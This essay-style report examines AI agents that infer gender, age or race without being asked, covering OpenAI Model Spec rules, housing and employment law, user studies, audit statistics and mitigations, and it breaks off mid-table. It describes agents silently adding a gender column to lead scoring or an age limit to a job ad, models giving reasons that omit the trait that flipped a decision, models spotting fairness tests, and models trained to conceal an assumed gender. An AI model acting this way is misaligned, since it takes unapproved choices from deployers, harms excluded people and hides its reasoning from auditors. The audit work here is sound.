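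The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes fairness a root-level rule. A model that helps someone make a decision may not show a preference based on demographic details or protected traits "unless legally or contextually required", as when a service has an age limit. OpenAI's example amounts to a paired test in which Mike and Maria submit the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem. If Mike gets 5 out of 5, giving Maria 4.5 is a violation. If Fatima fell in the ranking because of her name, the agent broke the same rule. Models may still discuss group differences, and refusing to report average SAT scores by ethnicity is also a violation.

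The rule is about decisions, so it hardly applies to "Ms Rossi" or "Sarah, 34", which give nobody an advantage. The phrase "contextually required" is also open to interpretation. A cosmetics company that wants an ad aimed at women doesn't strictly need to exclude men, but OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to forbid such ads.

### Two roommate ads

The same version of the Spec gives two examples in which a user wants a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active". One user adds "no white people", and the model should write the ad without that phrase and explain that a racial exclusion would be discriminatory. The other user adds "no parents", and the model should write the ad as requested, since refusing would violate the Spec.

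Read literally, the US Fair Housing Act would prohibit both ads, at least if "no parents" means no children in the apartment. The Act forbids housing ads that state a preference based on race or, since 1988, familial status, which mainly means having a child under 18 at home. This ban applies even to small owner-occupied buildings that are exempt from most of the Act.

However, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the Act more narrowly in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012). The website in that case asked users about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the Act doesn't cover choosing someone to share one's own home. On that reading, the Act forbids neither ad. New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there needn't follow the decision, and state and city law may add other rules.

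So the Act covers both ads or neither, depending on whether it applies to shared homes, which is disputed. An 1866 statute on property rights comes closer to matching OpenAI's distinction, because it covers race and not family status, but it may not apply to roommates. The better explanation for the distinction is moral. OpenAI put the first example under its rule against hateful content, and excluding people by race is insulting in a way that wanting a home without children isn't. But OpenAI also says that root-level rules should keep models from breaking the law, and a model that followed the "no parents" example could write an unlawful ad.

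Both users stated their exclusions, but the examples also have implications for defaults. If a model may not exclude people by race when a user tells it to, it certainly may not do so when nobody has. The model may write "no parents" because the user asked for it, which doesn't permit an agent to add the phrase to the ad of someone who didn't ask.

### What changed in October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. An age field that the deployer never mentioned is one such situation.

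Several of the changes are relevant to unprompted inference. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), describes a new section on context that requires the model to keep what a user said separate from what it guessed. That rule is about users, and Andrea Rossi appears only in a spreadsheet. But the new value of care extends to people who appear in the work, including Rossi.

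The rule on side effects used to be root-level but is now user-level, so a deployer can override it. By default, the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow. An age range that hides a job from everyone over 44 seems to cause that kind of harm, but the same range on an ad for desks probably doesn't.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and that they shouldn't infer that preference from what they think the user wants to hear. A model that decides a user is probably conservative therefore isn't allowed to slant its answers on that basis.

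Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. The new version adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegation or indirect action, which could matter for proxies. If the deployer has told the agent not to use gender, ranking by first name looks like an indirect way of using gender, provided the agent uses the names because they indicate it. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases.

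OpenAI acknowledges in both versions of the Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it. It therefore needn't be surprising when a model breaks a published rule, but doing so is still a fault.

### What the evidence supports

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of inference that a voice model might make about a speaker. An *ungrounded inference* is a claim that nobody could establish from the audio alone, such as one about the speaker's intelligence, race, religion, occupation or gender identity. A *sensitive trait attribution* is a claim that the audio could plausibly support, such as one about the speaker's accent or nationality.

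OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse some requests for inferences about a speaker and to hedge its answers to others. It should refuse to say how intelligent a speaker is, but if asked about an accent, it should give a hedged answer, such as that the person *sounds* British. The early version handled such requests correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%. OpenAI gives only a combined figure for the two kinds of request, so it's unclear whether the remaining errors were mostly guesses the model should have refused to make or answers it should have hedged.

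The distinction is useful but doesn't fully fit the lead file, because the same trait can fall in either category depending on the cue. Race counts as ungrounded when the cue is a voice, but models can often infer it correctly from a name, as the tests on voter files showed. Hedging is also harder for an agent than for a voice assistant. An agent can write "possibly female" in a note, but it can't hedge in an ad campaign's age field, which accepts only numbers.

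More importantly, the training covered only requests, so it may have done nothing about a "Ms" that nobody asked for.

The evidence standard is also too permissive. A script that looks up first names will get most people's gender right, but whether gender should affect who gets a letter doesn't depend on the script's accuracy.

### What people accept

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from participants' ChatGPT histories, and asked each of the 18 participants to rate their comfort with about a dozen of them. Participants chose half of these inferences, and the tool chose the rest from those it scored as most sensitive. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

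Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of those were of no use to the system. One woman agreed with the tool's conclusion about her planning habits but couldn't see why the tool would need that information. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising were the least acceptable, with an average comfort rating of 1.74. In those cases, people tended to object more to how the system could have known something than to what it knew.

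Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that take actions. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with anyone else. They also disliked the system treating something they had typed for a particular task as a fact about them.

The 200 leads agreed to even less. They gave the furniture company a postcode to have a desk delivered, and many have probably never heard of the agent now reading it. Of the three recipients in the study, the agent most resembles the outside tool. But about half of the participants found such tools hard to picture, and all 18 were Americans, most of whom knew AI well. So although the study is a good guide to what people might object to, it doesn't reliably show how many would.

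### The case for letting agents infer

In the same study, people were more comfortable with an inference the more useful it seemed, and one participant would overlook being "a little creeped out" to save time. An irrelevant letter also wastes a little of a lead's time. Human salespeople routinely guess at their customers' age and circumstances, and many customers would call this good service.

Agents sometimes guess a person's gender to be polite. A formal German letter normally opens with "Herr" or "Frau", and leaving out the title can look careless. An agent that asked about each of 20 names would be tiresome to work with.

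Refusing to estimate race can also hide discrimination. A company that has no data on its customers' race and won't estimate it can't tell whether its ranking disadvantages Black customers, and not knowing benefits the company more than the customers.

The argument for inference is strongest for children. Asking people their age is unreliable, because children lie about it. OpenAI's rules include extra protections for users aged 13 to 17, and a model can't apply them without some idea of who is a teenager. If it mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses some features for a while. The opposite mistake could expose a child to serious harm, so even an uncertain guess may be worth making.

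More generally, a ban on inference may be impossible to obey. The research on internal estimates suggests that models pick up gender from a name just by reading it. A rule against inferring might only teach models to stop mentioning what they have inferred, and a person can at least correct a stated guess.

### Replies

This last argument is a good reason to apply the rules to what agents state and do, which people can check, but it doesn't justify letting agents act on whatever they infer.

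Most personalisation doesn't need demographic inference, which weakens the personalisation argument. If a customer has bought twelve standing desks, the agent can suggest monitor arms without deciding whether the customer is a man. Inferring gender from the desks and then product preferences from gender adds two chances to be wrong. Accuracy isn't a sufficient defence either. The pension fund in *Manhart* lost its case even though its averages were correct.

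The errors also fall on some people more than others. At 94% accuracy, the figure from the X profiles, an agent that gave all 200 leads a title would get 12 of them wrong. Someone called Andrea or Robin would get the wrong title from one company after another, while someone called James rarely would. BISG's errors about race are also uneven.

Sharing a detail doesn't amount to consenting to whatever can be inferred from it, because people seldom know what can be inferred. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed each of 240 American adults four short texts and asked which of eight attributes, including age, sex and occupation, a language model could infer from each. Each text revealed one attribute. On average, participants spotted it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers, and only 8% of participants spotted it in all four texts.

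Even after the researchers told people the attribute, their attempts to rewrite each text to hide it succeeded only 28% of the time. One text said that turning 30 had been fine and that "folks respected me driving them around more", which revealed that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant rewrote this to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", and the model still inferred the occupation. Wang and colleagues used invented texts, so people may have tried less hard than they would to hide their own secrets. But the participants also knew that the survey was about inference, a warning few people get when they fill in an order form.

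In the same survey, 44% of respondents were at least slightly concerned about all four attributes they saw, and 28% weren't concerned about any. A deployer therefore can't assume either that the leads would object or that they have agreed.

The arguments about bias checks and children hold up best against these replies. Both have a limited purpose, and the people whose traits the model estimates, or others in their group, stand to benefit. An adult mistaken for a child can also correct the error if the product lets users prove their age. The argument from manners justifies a title where the language requires one. Personalisation is a poor reason to infer a protected trait, though it may be a good reason to infer a practical need, such as a bigger desk.

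### Wrong guesses and bad habits

If an agent writes "Ms Rossi" because it lacks a fact or skill, such as knowledge of Italian names, it has made a capability error. A fault of disposition occurs when the agent has what it needs to do better but does something else by default. The word "disposition" doesn't imply malice or a hidden plan.

One way to distinguish misalignment from a gap in knowledge is to supply the missing fact and check whether the agent still infers gender. If an agent that wrote "Ms Rossi" is told that the first name is usually a man's name in Italy, it will probably write "Mr Rossi" instead. It is still assigning a gender that the letter didn't need, but this is harder to notice when the guess is correct.

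OpenAI's 2025 list of risks made a similar distinction. *Misaligned goals* covered a model that pursues the wrong objective, such as deleting every file when the user says to clean up the desktop. *Execution errors* covered a model that understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine or spreading false information about someone. The two lists don't match exactly, because OpenAI counted a misunderstood task as a misaligned goal, and a misunderstanding can be a capability error.

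The 2026 version groups the two together as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz prefers to keep them separate, which seems right for demographic inference. Better knowledge of names would fix the first kind of fault in Rossi's letter but could make the second kind worse, because a more accurate agent has more reason to rely on its guesses.

### Six cases

The table applies the five standards to six defaults. The developer's rules come from the 2025 Spec, and some of the legal entries simplify the law considerably.

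| Case | Deployer | OpenAI's 2025 rules | Law | Evidence | Person described | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms" in an email | Minds if it's wrong | Hardly covered | Minor data protection issue in Europe | Weak for Andrea | Minds if it's wrong | Capability error plus a small bad habit |
| Invented buyer, "Sarah, 34" | Content, if the profile says she's invented | No breach | Lawful | None needed for fiction | Nobody real | Acceptable as fiction |
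| Gender column for lead scoring | Might approve if sales rise | Probable breach | Probably lawful in the US, doubtful in Europe | Good on gender, unproven on buying | Likely to object | Misaligned |
| Ages 25–44 on a job ad | Would object once informed | Breach | Probably unlawful | None | Would object, if they knew | Misaligned |
| Ages 25–44 on a toy ad | Mostly content | Minimum age defensible, maximum doubtful | Usually lawful | Partial | Few would mind | Minimum sensible, maximum careless |
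| Race estimated for a requested audit | Asked for it | No breach | Usually lawful in the US, restricted in Europe | Fair for groups, poor for individuals | Divided | Not misaligned |

The standards agree most clearly on the **job ad**. Nobody asked for the age range, the job doesn't depend on age, and the people excluded will never find out. Ignorance is a poor excuse, because a current model can almost certainly explain, if asked, that employers mustn't shut out older applicants. If it still enters "25 to 44", it is failing to apply that rule, perhaps because it treats the range as a routine form field and never connects it with employment law. This is still a fault of disposition, though a less alarming one than knowingly breaking the rule.

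The verdict changes when the same two numbers are used for a **toy ad**. Adults buy most toys, and there is good reason not to target children, so setting a minimum age is part of doing the job properly. EU law forbids platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. The maximum is harder to defend, because it excludes most grandparents and will lose the company sales. If the agent had entered "3 to 8" instead, it would have confused the child who plays with the toy with the adult who pays for it, which is simply a capability error. Grok appears to have made the same mistake in its invented buyer profiles.

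The buyer profile is harmless as long as everybody treats Sarah, the customer it describes, as fictional, because then it can't be wrong about a real person. It becomes a problem only if the agent later treats her age as a finding about real customers, which a deployer who approved the profile hasn't approved.

The "Ms" is the mildest real fault of the six, and it would have been easier to justify in a German letter. An example in OpenAI's 2026 version suggests how to handle such cases. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate lava cake. The model should check whether the user means to make an exception, and both ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing are violations. Similarly, an agent writing 20 letters might ask one question about the two or three names whose gender it can't infer.

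The company asked for the **fairness audit**, so the inference in it isn't unprompted. The case shows that estimating race isn't always a fault, even though race is the most sensitive trait in the table. The agent can still carry out the request badly. It should report results for groups, because the estimates are often wrong about individuals, and it shouldn't leave behind a "race" column that could be used in a later ranking. In Europe it should also raise the legal problem before starting.

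The standards disagree most about the **gender column**. The deployer might like the extra sales, and US law probably permits using gender for furniture leads. The first objection is that a manager would expect to decide whether gender affects who gets a letter, but the agent made that choice inside a script without telling anyone. If the agent had reported that first names improve the forecast, apparently because they indicate gender, and asked whether to use them, it would not have violated the deployer's standard.

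If the manager then says yes, the agent should probably still decline under OpenAI's fairness rule, because gender is useful here but not *required*, and no OpenAI customer can switch off a root-level rule. Someone who thinks ordinary marketing by gender is harmless will find this too strict, and the cosmetics example supports their view. But that is a disagreement about how far the rule should go, and it doesn't excuse an agent that never asked the manager.

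## How can an auditor detect it?

An auditor can find most stated inferences by searching what the agent wrote, including its code and tool settings. Detecting unstated inferences requires paired tests, and checking whether the model represents a trait requires access to its activations. Finding nothing with one method is weak evidence that the others would find nothing. For example, an agent may rank Fatima below Claire without ever writing down a demographic trait for either of them.

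| Question | Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent state a trait? | Log review | Attributions in emails, code, notes and settings | Assumptions the agent never wrote down |
| Does a cue to the trait change what the agent does? | Paired tests | That a name changed the decision, and by how much | Why the name mattered |
| Does the model represent the trait? | Probes of its activations | That its internal state carries information about gender or race | That it used the information |

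The furniture company could do the log review and the paired tests itself. Probing usually requires an open model or the developer's help, because commercial services don't give customers the model's activations.

### Searching the logs

The auditor should look for at least these things:

- Columns that appear in the agent's working files but not in the original lead file, such as "gender" or "segment".
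- Code that takes a first name as input, whatever it calls the result. A variable named "tone" can hold a guessed gender.
- Tool arguments, especially the age, gender and audience fields of the ad account. Comparing them with the platform's defaults avoids blaming the agent for a setting it left alone.
- Saved notes about customers, including pronouns and descriptions such as "retired" or "young mum".
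- Forms of address in letters and, in languages such as Spanish, gendered word endings.

An auditor can use ordinary software to check columns and tool arguments. In the customer-record tests by Banerjee and colleagues, programs check the agent's tool calls, their arguments and the saved records. A judge model grades only the wording of replies and can't overrule the programs. A prohibited call counts against the agent even if the tool rejected it. This is a good rule to copy, because an agent that tried to restrict an ad by gender made the same choice whether or not the platform accepted the restriction.

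A keyword search will also return plenty of harmless text, so the auditor can have a judge model label each hit as copied from the file, requested, needed for the task, usual for this kind of document, or none of these. The judge needs the deployer's instructions and the customer's original row to distinguish a guessed "Ms" from one the agent copied.

People should label a sample of the same passages without seeing the judge's answers. The MirageBench team did this, and Banerjee and colleagues compared 108 of their judge's decisions with people's. Overall agreement can be misleading when attributions are rare. If 20 of 1,000 passages contain one, a judge that flags nothing still agrees with people 98% of the time. The auditor should measure what share of the real attributions the judge finds and what share of its flags are correct. This requires people to read some passages that neither the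 search nor the judge picked out.

### How many pairs does a paired test need?

Suppose the auditor runs the same lead as Claire and as Fatima, many times over with different leads, and records who gets a letter. In most pairs the two names will get the same result. Only the discordant pairs, in which one name gets a letter and the other doesn't, show a direction. McNemar's test checks whether they lean one way by more than chance would explain:

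z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only Claire gets a letter, and c the number in which only Fatima does. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models.

For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the auditor needs roughly this many pairs:

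n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

Here d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap between the rates at which the two names get a letter. If 10% of pairs are discordant and the gap is 3 percentage points, only Claire gets a letter in 6.5% of pairs and only Fatima in 3.5%. The formula gives a sample size of about 870 pairs. With 200 pairs, one for each lead, the auditor would detect that gap only about 27% of the time. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 3,500 pairs.

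### Noise from long runs

An agent's results can change between runs even when the names stay the same. When Banerjee and colleagues reran their top system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the 555 customer-record tasks, it passed 480 tasks both times, but 30 results switched between pass and fail. In a paired test, such switches would look like discordant pairs.

Long tasks make this worse, because a chance decision early in the task, such as how much weight to give recent purchases, affects everything after it. If noise raises the share of discordant pairs from 10% to 20%, detecting the same 3-point gap takes about 1,740 pairs instead of 870. The auditor should therefore run the unchanged file several times first, to measure how much the ranking varies between identical runs.

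An auditor can easily mistake random variation between runs for a demographic gap. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same profile under six names, each suggesting a different combination of race and gender. In an earlier draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is normally wider than the difference between two. If the noise is normally distributed, it is 2.25 times as wide on average, even when the names have no effect.

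The corrected test shuffles the group labels within each profile thousands of times and checks how often the shuffled group averages differ as much as the real ones. In four of the hiring conditions, it found a consistent difference between groups. This difference was less than a third of the size of the ordinary variation between calls, so an auditor looking only at the spread would have missed it.

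### Choosing the names and disguising the test

Running Claire and Fatima through 870 pairs would show a lot about those two names but little about women of different ethnicities, because each name has its own associations. Suppose results for individual names within a group have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one name per group, this variation alone gives the comparison between groups a standard error of about 2.8 points, and adding more leads won't reduce that error. Using 20 names per group reduces it to about 0.6 points.

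Testing more names won't remove an association that all of a group's names share. Morla and colleagues found that the social class models inferred from a name correlated with the race associated with it. A different kind of cue, such as membership of an organization, can help separate the effects of race and class, but its results may disagree with those from names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and co-authors with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues to the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

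*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) suggests that someone read a sample of the test versions if a language model writes them, because the model may add stereotypes. The generator that Arcuschin and colleagues used once gave a Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, a combination that a lender might notice simply because it is unlikely.

Models can also recognise a test. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients. When the models had to rank four copies of one application under different names, they tied them every time. In response to an open question afterwards about the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may simply reflect identical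 content. Either way, such a comparison can't show how a model ranks people whose applications differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran disguised other sets by mixing stronger and weaker applications and balancing the names across them. The models volunteered that these sets were a fairness test only 2% of the time. The researchers also planted artificial disparities in some rankings to find out what the audit could detect. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Their main result was that none of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, but this doesn't rule out a gap of 0.10.

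Their audit also shows how a careless comparison can mislead. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. In a side test with reworded instructions, a large racial gap arose only because the two groups had received different applications.

### Wrong demographic labels

In a paired test, the auditor assigns the names and knows which group each one is meant to suggest. An auditor who studies letters sent to real customers has to estimate each customer's gender or race, and errors in those estimates can hide a gap between groups.

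Errors in the auditor's gender labels can shrink the measured gap. Suppose half the leads are women, 15% of women and 5% of men get letters, and the auditor mislabels 15% of each group. The people labelled women are then 85% women and 15% men, so 13.5% of them get letters, compared with 6.5% of those labelled men. The measured gap is 7 points, but the true gap is 10. With equal groups and the same error rate *e* in both, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − 2*e*), which is 0.7 here. Dividing the measured gap by 0.7 gives the right answer on average, but it also magnifies chance variation, so the auditor needs about twice as many people as with perfect labels for the same precision.

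Errors in race labels can be much larger and vary more between groups. In their 2025 paper on inferred attributes in ad audits, Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters, assigning a race when its probability exceeded 50%. About 47% of the people labelled Black were White, and 14% of those labelled White were Black. At these error rates, a 10-point gap would shrink to about 3.5 points.

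Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, label errors make any skew between a pair of ads look smaller but don't create skew where there is none. To correct for this, they use the known error rates and the total number of people in each labelled group who saw the ad to estimate how strongly the platform favoured one group. They then estimate how many viewers of each race there were and repeat the significance test. They didn't test the correction on live ads, but in simulations it detected skew that the uncorrected test missed when the audience or the skew was small.

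The correction could make the estimate less accurate for an agent, because it assumes that the platform responds to people's true race. The lead-ranking agent is given only a name. If the agent and the auditor both mistake Andrea Rossi for a woman, the auditor's label still matches the agent's assumption. When they make all the same mistakes, the measured gap is already larger than the real gap between men and women, and the correction would exaggerate it further.

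### Testing for proxies

A gap in outcomes doesn't show which calculation caused it. Datta and colleagues therefore check each intermediate result inside a program for proxy use. Under their 2017 definition, a program uses a proxy when an intermediate result is associated with the trait and influences the output.

For the association to count, the intermediate result and the trait must each predict the other. Otherwise almost any use of a postcode would count, since postcodes often predict race. The auditor measures influence by replacing one person's intermediate result with another person's and checking how often the decision changes. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the auditor sets a threshold for each.

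Checking for proxies works well if the agent ranks leads with a script. Suppose the script calculates a "relationship score" from first names. The auditor can check whether the score differs between men and women, then shuffle the scores among the leads and see whether the top 20 changes. If the score differs by gender and shuffling it changes the top 20, the script is using a proxy for gender, regardless of the score's name.

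If the agent ranks the leads by reading them, the auditor has no program text to divide into steps. The closest equivalent is to suppress the model's internal estimate of the trait and see whether the decisions change, as in the college experiment by Karvonen and Marks. This test is less precise, since a network may spread the information over many activations. Even in ordinary programs, the method of Datta and colleagues can miss many weak proxies that together form a strong one.

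Sharma, in the November 2026 paper on lending variables, tests the data instead of the decision. A column's proxy capacity is the highest share of group members found at any of its values or within any range of values. The test flags the column if that share reaches a threshold *T*:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole file, and B is how many times more common the value must be among members than among everyone else. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the file and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A flat 95% threshold for both would require far stronger evidence for the smaller group.

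The maximum shows clues that an average would hide. Suppose the lead file has equal numbers of men and women and a "memberships" column that contains "Women in Architecture" for ten women and is blank for everyone else. The column's correlation with gender is only about 0.23, but it reveals the gender of those ten women. Small groups also produce extreme shares by chance, so Sharma recommends a confidence interval and a minimum size for each range.

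An auditor could screen every column this way before the agent sees the file, and then any columns the agent adds. Free text is harder to screen because the clue may be spread across a paragraph. Even a column with a high capacity may never affect the ranking.

### What the model knows but doesn't say

If the agent's written reasoning mentions a customer's gender, the auditor should follow it up. But if gender isn't mentioned, that is only weak evidence that it played no part, because a model can easily write a plausible reason for a simple decision without listing everything that affected it. The flipped interview decisions in Karvonen and Marks's study showed this, and Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar gap in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision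 flipped. For one pair of applications, it called the debt ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

Asking the model directly may not help either. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained versions of a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, to answer as though the user were a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A second, smaller model acted as auditor and had to guess the gender. The best techniques had the trained model continue a partly written text instead of answering a question. With these, the auditor guessed correctly over 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a question about gender without retrieving the gender it was trained to assume.

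One round of training gave these models a single fact to hide, so the result is encouraging but limited. It also doesn't apply directly to Andrea Rossi. Cywiński and colleagues could check the activation tools against the original model, which had no secret to find. An auditor has no such comparison for a name, and forcing the model to guess Andrea's gender wouldn't show that it had made the same guess while ranking the leads.

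### Do business benchmarks check for this?

Most benchmarks that give agents realistic business tools don't test for demographic attributions, and the one that varies demographics doesn't include tool use. In Banerjee and colleagues' customer-record benchmark, 165 of the 555 tasks include something the agent must not do, such as changing a protected record or using another customer's details. The main paper describes no check for guessed gender, age or race. Adding one looks straightforward, because a rule against filling in an age range would have the same form as the existing rules.

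*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai et al., 2026) tested agents that set prices for 24 customers whose preferences they had to learn from sales. The researchers kept the customers abstract so that the agents couldn't fall back on stereotypes. That makes the study a cleaner test of pricing, but it removes the behaviour an auditor would want to see. A useful extension would be to give the same customers names and check whether the prices change.

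*AgentFairBench* varies names across hiring, lending and medical triage, but each decision is a single model call. In one condition the model can request more information, though it never receives any. The benchmark doesn't test age, because a name alone isn't enough to indicate someone's age. An agent could therefore do well on all three benchmarks and still enter "25 to 44" as the age range for an ad campaign, unprompted.

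### A protocol for the 200 leads

Running the agent many times needn't be expensive. In the customer-record tests, even the most expensive system cost about 34 cents per task, although ranking 200 leads and setting up a campaign would probably cost more. The auditor should use test copies of the company's accounts, so that repeated runs don't send letters to real customers.

1. **Write the rules first.** Decide which attributions the task allows. Here the agent may use a title only if the company's template has one, and it may not set an age or gender for the ads unless the company chooses them.
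2. **Run the unchanged task 60 times and search the logs.** If no gender column appears in 60 runs, the true rate is probably below 5%. Twenty clean runs would leave open a rate of up to 14%.
3. **Measure the noise.** Use the same runs to count how many of the top 20 leads change when nothing in the file has.
4. **Swap the names.** Give each lead one woman's name and one man's name, drawn from at least 20 of each. In one run, a random half of the leads have women's names, and in the partner run every lead has its other name. The row order stays the same within a pair of runs and changes between pairs.
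5. **Count pairs of runs, not leads.** Each pair of runs gives 200 comparisons, so five would seem to exceed the 870 needed. But the leads compete for 20 places and the same rows keep returning, so the comparisons aren't independent. Twenty pairs of runs is a safer start, with each pair treated as one observation in the significance test.
6. **Repeat for ethnicity and age.** For age, use first names from different generations, such as Doris and Chloe. Shortening the purchase history would also remove a legitimate reason to expect another order.
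7. **Plant a bias.** In a separate copy, tell the agent to favour men slightly. If the audit misses this, it could also miss a real bias of the same size.
8. **Read the draft campaigns.** Check the age range, gender setting, picture, budget and uploaded customer list, including how many of the people on that list are women.
9. **Trace any gap.** If the agent used a script, run the script alone with the names swapped. If the gap appears there, the auditor can find the responsible line. If it doesn't, the cause is probably in what the agent read or decided before writing the script.
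10. **Test again after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools.** In the interview experiments, adding details about the employer was enough to produce a gap.

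## What reduces it, and what does each remedy cost?

When an audit finds a gap, a company can change what the agent reads, what its instructions say, how the model computes its answer, or what its tools allow. Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, and they usually keep a model from stating a person's demographic traits, but they don't reliably keep it from acting on them. Editing the model's internal activity has worked much better in hiring tests, but it requires an open model.

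### Removing names and other cues

The agent doesn't need names to rank the 200 leads. The company can replace each name with a row number, have the agent rank the rows, and restore the names for the letters. Changing Claire to Fatima then can't affect the ranking, because the agent never sees either name.

Tan and colleagues showed that models can still recover gender and ethnicity from the languages, hobbies and activities on a résumé without a name. But removing those details can also remove information an employer may need, such as whether an applicant speaks Mandarin. Past purchases can also suggest a customer's gender, but they are probably the furniture company's best way to predict future ones.

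The company also has to remove the names before any model reads them. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, such as changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple classifier that looked only at word use could still reliably tell the men's résumés from the women's, because the models had chosen slightly differently between neutral words with the same meaning. The difference between Turkish and German names left a weaker trace.

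If software removes the names only after the agent has summarised each customer's history, the summaries may still contain traces of gender that affect the ranking. Leininger and colleagues didn't test whether a screening model would respond to such traces, but removing the names before the agent writes the summaries takes no extra work.

### Telling the model not to guess

Panda and colleagues removed most of the guesses about gender and race in DAIQ by adding an instruction to the prompt: "Do not make assumptions based on stereotypes, generalizations, or vague language." If the question held no clear clues, the model had to say so and answer "Unknown". The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

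Most of the remaining guesses were that the writer was highly educated. Claude 3.5 Haiku also still guessed income and location more often than the other models did.

None of the questions contained a real clue, so a model that always answered "Unknown" would have got a perfect score. The experiment can't show how often the instruction would make a model withhold something it had good reason to say, such as "he" for a customer whose record gives his gender.

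It also measured only what the models stated. In a separate comparison, three models answered the questions normally and then for a user described as male or female. Each model's normal answers were slightly closer to the ones it gave for the gender it had guessed. Panda and colleagues don't report repeating this comparison with the new instruction, so a model that writes "Unknown" might still tailor its answer to the gender it guesses.

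### Telling the model not to discriminate

The four instructions that Karvonen and Marks used in their interview experiments were:

1. A reminder that it is illegal to discriminate by gender, race or pregnancy.
2. An emphatic warning against favouring or disfavouring any group, which mentions legal consequences.
3. An instruction to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements.
4. A long statement on fairness, which warns that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

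The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose to interview Black candidates than White ones when the prompt included details about Meta.

| Model | Legal reminder | Emphatic warning | Hidden assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
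| Gemma 3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Each instruction worked best for at least one model. The legal reminder nearly removed GPT-4o's gap but was the worst of the four for Claude. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each figure rests on only about 110 to 120 résumés. Still, a deployer can't assume that the best instruction for one model will work on another. Mistral's gap was still 13 points with the long statement, which warned against this kind of bias.

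*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with gender. Neither a statement encouraging diversity nor a request for reasons consistently reduced the difference between men and women. Asking for reasons also made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate at all.

### Asking a copy that can't see the trait

People find it hard to decide as if they didn't know something, and models seem to have the same difficulty. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions of each decision stated the person's race and gender, and one left both out. They measured how far each answer moved from the one given without race and gender, in log-odds. A difference of 1 in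 log-odds multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
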